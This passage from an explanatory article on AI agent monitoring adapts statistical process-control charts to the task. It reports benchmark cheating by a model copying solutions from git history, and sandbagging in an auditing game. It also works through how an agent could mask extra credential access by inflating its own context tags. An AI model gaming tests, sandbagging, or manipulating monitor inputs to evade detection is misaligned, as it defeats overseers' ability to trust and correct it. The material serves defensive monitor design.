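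The method took about 26 seconds per input for a model with 8 billion parameters, so a million inputs would take one processor about 300 days. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster detector. Backdoors may also be an easy case, because researchers train them in as a separate behaviour. By contrast, an agent that copies a solution from the git history uses the same commands as one that is investigating a bug.

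The trusted set could contain the fault. An experiment tested this with an image classifier by mixing images with a backdoor trigger into the trusted set. The table shows the scores for two ways of combining the correlations.

| Contamination of the trusted set | Average over all images | Best-matching class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
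| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

Contaminating the trusted set with a different trigger made almost no difference. A fault in the trusted set therefore makes the detector less sensitive to that particular fault. Detection was still fairly good at 5% contamination, the highest level tested.

Real trusted sets could be much worse. The researchers point out that you have to trust how the model produced each output as well as the output itself. A company might build its trusted set from runs that passed their tests, but on SWEBench Pro, such a set of Fable 5's runs could have been full of copied solutions.

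### One fault against four baselines

Luo and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the four choices. Fable 5's rate of confirmed cheating on SWEBench Pro was 73%. The gap in the last column is how much of that rate would stand out against each baseline.

| Comparison group | What counts as normal | Cheating rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Habits common to leading models | 68% | 5 points |
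| An earlier version (Opus 4.7) | Anything inherited | 24% | 49 points |
| The same model on other tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Anything the model does everywhere | 1% | 72 points |
| Runs that reviewers have confirmed as honest | Anything the reviewers missed | 0% by definition | 73 points |

The rates come from different sets of tasks, and Luo and colleagues did not equalise the models' access to git history, so part of each gap may reflect the setup. The order would also change for another fault. If Fable 5 had cheated on every benchmark, its behaviour on other tasks would have been a useless baseline, but comparing it with an older model might still have exposed the cheating. A comparison with OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra, which had no confirmed cheating on SWEBench Pro, would have shown the full 73-point gap.

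A large difference in cheating between two groups only helps if the reviewer can find it among the harmless differences. Terminal-Bench and SWEBench Pro contain different tasks, so most differences between Fable 5's actions on the two benchmarks will have nothing to do with cheating. Comparing two models on the same tasks produces fewer harmless differences, but the models are also more likely to encounter the same loophole, and if both exploit it, the comparison may not reveal it.

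Reviewers can use more than one comparison group. Zhong and colleagues spent about $35 processing 11,855 actions. Most of that went on summaries, which don't depend on how the actions are grouped. A company could therefore summarise its runs once and compare them by model, version and task for little extra money, although someone would still have to read the results of each comparison.

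## How can a monitor be checked for signals it hides?

A conditioned monitor raises no alarm when nothing has changed, but also when its context variable accounts for a change, and its output doesn't distinguish the two cases. Factory engineers have a similar problem, because a fault at one stage of a production line also affects the output of later stages. They added a second chart, and operators of AI agents can do the same. Operators can also test a monitor directly by planting misbehaviour in its data.

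### Cause-selecting charts

In the early 1980s, Zhang proposed the cause-selecting chart for production lines whose stages depend on each other. Let X be a quality measurement after the first stage and Y one after the second. Engineers use data from normal operation to fit a line that predicts Y from X, then chart the difference

z = Y − (b₀ + b₁X).

This difference reflects how the second stage handled its input. The chart of z is designed not to signal when only the first stage fails, so a second chart is needed. According to *Monitoring and Diagnosing Multistage Processes* (Asadzadeh, Aghaie and Yang, 2008), the standard advice comes from *A Review and Analysis of Cause-Selecting Control Charts* (Wade and Woodall, 1993), which strongly recommended charting X as well. The table gives the four possible results and applies them to the coding agent, where X is the share of steps tagged "authentication"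 and Y is the number of times the agent opens credentials.

| Chart of X | Chart of z | In a factory | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | Both stages have a fault | The tags have changed, and so has behaviour within them |
| Alarm | Silent | The first stage has a fault | The tags have changed, and openings have followed as usual |
| Silent | Alarm | The second stage has a fault | Behaviour within the tags has changed |
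| Silent | Silent | Neither stage has a fault | Neither has changed enough to detect |

When the tagged share rises from 5% to 25% and the rates within tags stay the same, only the chart of X raises an alarm. A factory engineer would then inspect the first stage. The company has to find out whether users brought more login work or the agent began to tag steps differently. It can't tell which from the charts, but with only the chart of z it would have no reason to investigate.

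Together, the two charts cover every change in overall behaviour, because P(S) depends only on P(S | C) and P(C). The chart of C shows the changes that conditioning on C removes. In practice, two small changes may each stay within their chart's limits, and a chart of one summary of C can miss other changes in its distribution. For example, average session length can stay the same while very short and very long sessions both become more common. The English health service does something similar by publishing palliative-care rates beside its mortality indicator, although it also leaves the palliative-care code out of the baseline.

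Separate charts of X and Y would not be enough. Nascimento, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0*, describe two measurements that normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Then one starts to rise when the other falls, but each stays within its usual range. Separate three-sigma charts take about 370 points to raise an alarm, no better than chance. A chart of their joint distribution takes two points on average, and a chart of z with three-sigma limits would be about as fast.

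### A multi-stage chart for a maternity unit

Hospitals have more than two stages to monitor. *Monitoring of process and risk-adjusted medical outcomes using a multi-stage MEWMA chart* (Ayad and Sibanda, 2020) models four outcomes of childbirth: a prolonged first stage of labour, a prolonged second stage, a severe tear and heavy bleeding. Each outcome depends on the mother's risk factors and on what staff did, and the later outcomes also depend on some of the earlier ones. A severe tear, for example, multiplies the odds of heavy bleeding by about 3.6. The chart combines all the coefficients of this model into one statistic, which gives the most weight to recent patients.

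The coefficients were estimated from the records of a Bristol hospital, and the chart was set to give one false alarm in 200 patients on average. Changes were simulated at different stages. The table shows the average number of patients before an alarm.

| What changed | Doubled | Tripled | Five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for the effect of instruments on severe tears | 182 | 140 | 77 |
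| Coefficient for the effect of instruments on heavy bleeding | 138 | 89 | 66 |
| Probability of a severe tear | 125 | 82 | 47 |

The chart detects changes at an intermediate stage as well as at the last one, but slowly. At the hospital's rate of about 6,400 births a year, it would give a false alarm every 11 days on average and take about seven days to detect a doubling of severe tears. These figures hardly support Ayad and Sibanda's description of the chart as efficient for small shifts. Some of the results are also erratic. When Ayad and Sibanda changed the coefficient for the effect of a tear on bleeding, the chart took an average of 119 patients to detect a doubling, 22 for a tripling and 98 for a quadrupling, although a larger change should be easier to detect.

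The chart also has a gap that matters more for agent monitoring. It conditions on whether staff used instruments to deliver the baby, but it does not model how often they do. If staff began to use instruments on twice as many women, tears and bleeding would become more common, but the chart's expected rates would rise too, hiding the increase. Unlike the mother's risk factors, the use of instruments is the staff's decision. A separate chart of instrument use would close the gap.

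Separate charts also help to interpret an alarm from a combined chart. In *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events* (2025), a combined chart of pipeline accidents raised an alarm but didn't show which of its two components had changed. Separate charts linked the alarm to one of them, and the change was an improvement.

### Planting a change

Charting C helps only with the context variables that the operators think to chart. A more direct check is to add misbehaviour of a known size to the data and see how much of it the monitor reports. For a conditioned monitor, that takes five steps:

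1. Take a period of normal data that played no part in estimating the baseline.
2. Add a known amount of misbehaviour to the behaviour score, S.
3. Change the context variable, C, in the way that real misbehaviour would change it.
4. Recalculate the expected score and measure how much of the added amount still stands out.
5. Repeat with other amounts and other periods.

If testers skip the third step, they plant the change only in S. Nothing in the test can then move the baseline, so the monitor looks more sensitive than it is.

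Saleh, Woodall and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Critique of Auxiliary Information-Based Process Monitoring Methods*, simulated charts that adjust a quality measurement, Y, for a related variable, X, on the assumption that the mean of X never changes. With a correlation of 0.5 between X and Y, they raised Y by two standard errors. When X stayed the same, the chart raised an alarm after 3.3 samples on average. When they also moved X far enough to account for the whole rise in Y, the alarm took 200 samples on average, the same as when nothing had changed. The average remained 200 for any size of shift in Y, as long as X moved to match.

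Between those extremes, the result depends on how far X moves. The table shows averages calculated for the same rise in Y, with simple charts that each give one false alarm in 200 samples.

| Movement in X (standard errors) | Rise in Y left after adjustment | Samples before the adjusted chart raises an alarm | Samples before a chart of X raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3 | 200 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 7 | 28 |
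| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 76 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 200 | 1.1 |

X has to move twice as far as Y to hide the rise completely, so the change in X is very easy to see. In every row, at least one of the two charts raises an alarm within about seven samples. So complete masking is mainly a danger when nobody charts X. Saleh and colleagues warn against the adjusted charts for this reason, and point out that adding a chart of X turns the method into a cause-selecting chart.

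They also introduced a change in X alone. With a correlation of 0.75, shifting X by one standard error cut the average wait for an alarm from 200 samples to 21 on the simplest chart, even though Y was normal. They count these as false alarms, which is right in a factory where only Y matters. For an agent, such an alarm could be useful because it might mean the agent had begun to label ordinary steps as authentication work.

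### Planting extra credentials openings

To test its monitor of credentials openings, the company could take a normal month of 10,000 steps, in which the agent opened credentials 245 times, and add 200 openings in steps that had none. If the agent needs the "authentication" tag to get access, the test should also add at least one tag for each extra opening. A careful agent might add more tags than it needs, to keep openings rare among tagged steps. Each extra tag raises the expected number of openings by 0.29, because the agent normally opens credentials in 30% of tagged steps and 1% of untagged ones.

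| Extra tags per extra opening | Openings expected | Openings observed | Excess reported | Share of the planted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 245 | 445 | 200 | 100% |
| 1 | 303 | 445 | 142 | 71% |
| 2 | 361 | 445 | 84 | 42% |
| 3.45 | 445 | 445 | 0 | 0% |

A test that left the tags alone would produce only the first row. If the steps are independent and the limit is three standard deviations, the company would conclude that the monitor has an even chance of catching about 42 extra openings a month. With two extra tags per opening, there would have to be about 112 extra openings a month for the monitor to have that chance.

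The company must decide how many tags to add, and past data can't help because they contain no misbehaviour of this kind. It could try several numbers, as in the table, and report the one at which the monitor fails. It could also have a red team train or instruct an agent to seek access in an isolated copy of the system, then record everything the agent does. That agent would choose its own tags, so the testers would not have to guess, although an agent that misbehaved for other reasons might choose differently.

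Cobb and Van Looveren planted harmful drift only within contexts, so their experiments measure sensitivity to faults that don't change the context. Taylor and colleagues' auditing game came closer to a full test, because Cedar's sandbagging also lowered the related scores that an auditor might have used as a baseline.

To measure how quickly residual charts detect faults, Loredo and colleagues (2002) shifted one of the input variables. Asadzadeh and colleagues point out that the charts adjusted for those inputs, so they were supposed to ignore such a shift. For simulations, Asadzadeh and colleagues recommend generating the upstream variable first and calculating the downstream one from it, as happens in a factory. A change introduced upstream then carries through to every variable that depends on it.

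Testers should also repeat the exercise with baselines from several periods. When engineers estimate a cause-selecting chart's limits from a small sample, the average wait for a false alarm can be about 525 points, longer than the intended 370. Yet the chance of a false alarm at any one point is about 0.006, more than twice the intended rate. The average wait is long because a few charts happen to get limits so wide that they almost never raise an alarm. The share of charts that raise a false alarm within a month would be a more informative measure.

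### Running pooled and conditioned monitors together

Another way to find signal that conditioning has absorbed is to keep the pooled monitor running beside the conditioned one. In *Optimal Process Control for Multiple Dependent Subprocesses*, Yang (1998) pairs a chart of the last stage's raw output with a chart of that output adjusted for earlier stages. If only the raw chart raises an alarm, engineers check the earlier stages. If both do, they check the last stage and possibly the earlier ones.

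If the pooled monitor raises an alarm and the conditional monitor does not, the agent's overall behaviour has changed and the context variable accounts for the change. A reviewer then has to decide whether to accept that explanation. If the context is a tag the agent assigns to its own steps, the reviewer could read a sample of the newly tagged steps and check whether the tasks called for them.

Yang's rules do not cover an alarm from the adjusted chart alone, which can happen for two reasons. The adjusted chart has less noise, so it may detect a fault sooner. Or two changes may cancel in the total, as they did when the authentication tag disappeared and openings rose in other steps. An operator should not dismiss such an alarm just because the total looks normal.

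The company could also record how often the two monitors disagree in normal operation. Nascimento and colleagues call an alarm "absorbed" when a single-variable chart raises it and their joint chart does not. Separate charts of acidity and phosphate flagged four of their 55 water samples. The joint chart absorbed one of the four, because the sample's unusual acidity was consistent with its phosphate level. If a company's conditioned monitor normally absorbs a quarter of pooled alarms and then begins to absorb most of them, someone should find out why the context variable now accounts for so many more.

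A second chart brings extra false alarms. Hauck (1997), in *Extensions to Regression Adjustment Techniques in Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring*, gives the standard formula for p independent charts, each with a false-alarm probability of α:

joint probability = 1 − (1 − α)^p.

Two three-sigma charts together have a 0.0054 probability of a false alarm at each point, or about one false alarm in 185 points instead of one in 370 for a single chart. Twenty charts give one in about 20 points, and 200 charts give one in about two. A company that charts every context variable it can think of will soon have more alarms than it can investigate.

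The simplest correction is to divide α by the number of charts. For two charts, this moves the limits from 3 to about 3.2 standard deviations, which brings the combined false-alarm rate back to its original level or lower. However, a chart then needs about 73 points, up from 44, to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation.

Pooled and conditioned monitors use the same behaviour score, so they often raise false alarms at the same time. The formula for independent charts therefore gives a cautious estimate of the probability that at least one of them raises a false alarm. Yang used this formula in a cotton-spinning example to set limits that would minimise the total cost of faults, inspections and false alarms. The limits were 2.2 standard deviations for the raw chart and 1.8 for the adjusted one, which gave a joint false-alarm probability of 0.0977, just under Yang's maximum of 0.1.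 For jointly normal data, the true probability can only be the same or lower, although Yang states that the dependence between the charts makes it higher.

Dividing α controls only the alarms that arise by chance. A pooled monitor also raises an alarm whenever the workload changes enough, and no correction for multiple tests removes those alarms. In the example with editing and deployment work, suppose the number of deployment sessions varies by about 100 from month to month. The total would then exceed the pooled limit of 68 openings in about one month in six, with no change in the agent. Raising the limit would reduce these alarms but make the monitor less sensitive to changes in the agent.

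It makes more sense to treat the two kinds of alarm differently. An alarm from the conditioned monitor could go to someone immediately, while one raised only by the pooled monitor could go into a monthly review of a few dozen sessions. The reviewers would spend some time on harmless changes in workload, but someone would always check the explanation when a context variable appeared to account for a large rise in openings.

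### Questions to ask about a context variable

Five questions can help designers choose context variables before they build a monitor. They are a synthesis of the work described so far, not an established standard.

- **Was it fixed before the behaviour?** A later value may be a consequence of the behaviour, although an earlier one is not always safe.
- **Can the system set it or influence it?** Hawkins's rule for factory charts, as Asadzadeh and colleagues report it, is to adjust a measurement only for variables that a shift in it does not affect. For an agent, the rule should also exclude variables that it could change in order to misbehave.
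- **Does someone else measure it?** English hospitals could alter their expected deaths because their own staff recorded the codes.
- **Would a reviewer accept it as an excuse?** A diploma predicted promotion at Duke Power, but the court did not accept it as a justification.
- **Does anyone monitor it?** If not, a change in it can hide a change in behaviour indefinitely.

The table applies the questions to four variables that a company might use to predict how often its coding agent opens credentials.

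| Question | Type of request, classified before the agent starts | Team that sent the task | Agent's own tag | Access granted during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the behaviour? | Yes | Yes | Not reliably | Yes, before the file is opened |
| Can the agent influence it? | No, if a person wrote the request | No | Yes | Yes, by asking |
| Measured independently? | Yes, by a separate classifier | Yes, from login records | No | Yes, by the access system |
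| Acceptable as an excuse? | Yes, if such requests need credentials | Only as a rough guide to the work | No, because the task may not need them | No, because approval does not show need |
| Monitored itself? | Easy to chart | Easy to chart | Chart it | Chart it |
| Use in the baseline? | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |

The type of request is the best candidate to condition on. It explains most of the harmless variation that the agent's tag explains, but the agent cannot change it after the user has sent the request. The classifier that assigns the type should see only the request, not the agent's actions.

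Conditioning on the team satisfies most of the questions but may add little. Infrastructure staff make more requests that need credentials, but the type of request already captures much of that difference, and dividing the reference data among ten teams would leave little for each. The company could leave the team out of the baseline and consider it only when investigating an alarm.

Access granted during the run shows that early timing and independent measurement are not enough to make a variable safe to condition on. The access system records each approval accurately, and the approval comes before the agent opens the file. But the agent decides when to ask, and users tend to approve. If the baseline included approvals, an agent could raise its expected number of file openings by asking more often. The company should chart the number of access requests as a separate behaviour.

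The answers can also change when the system does. If agents begin to write some of the requests, request type will be a safe context variable only for requests from people. The company would need to estimate its baseline from those and review the agent-written requests separately.
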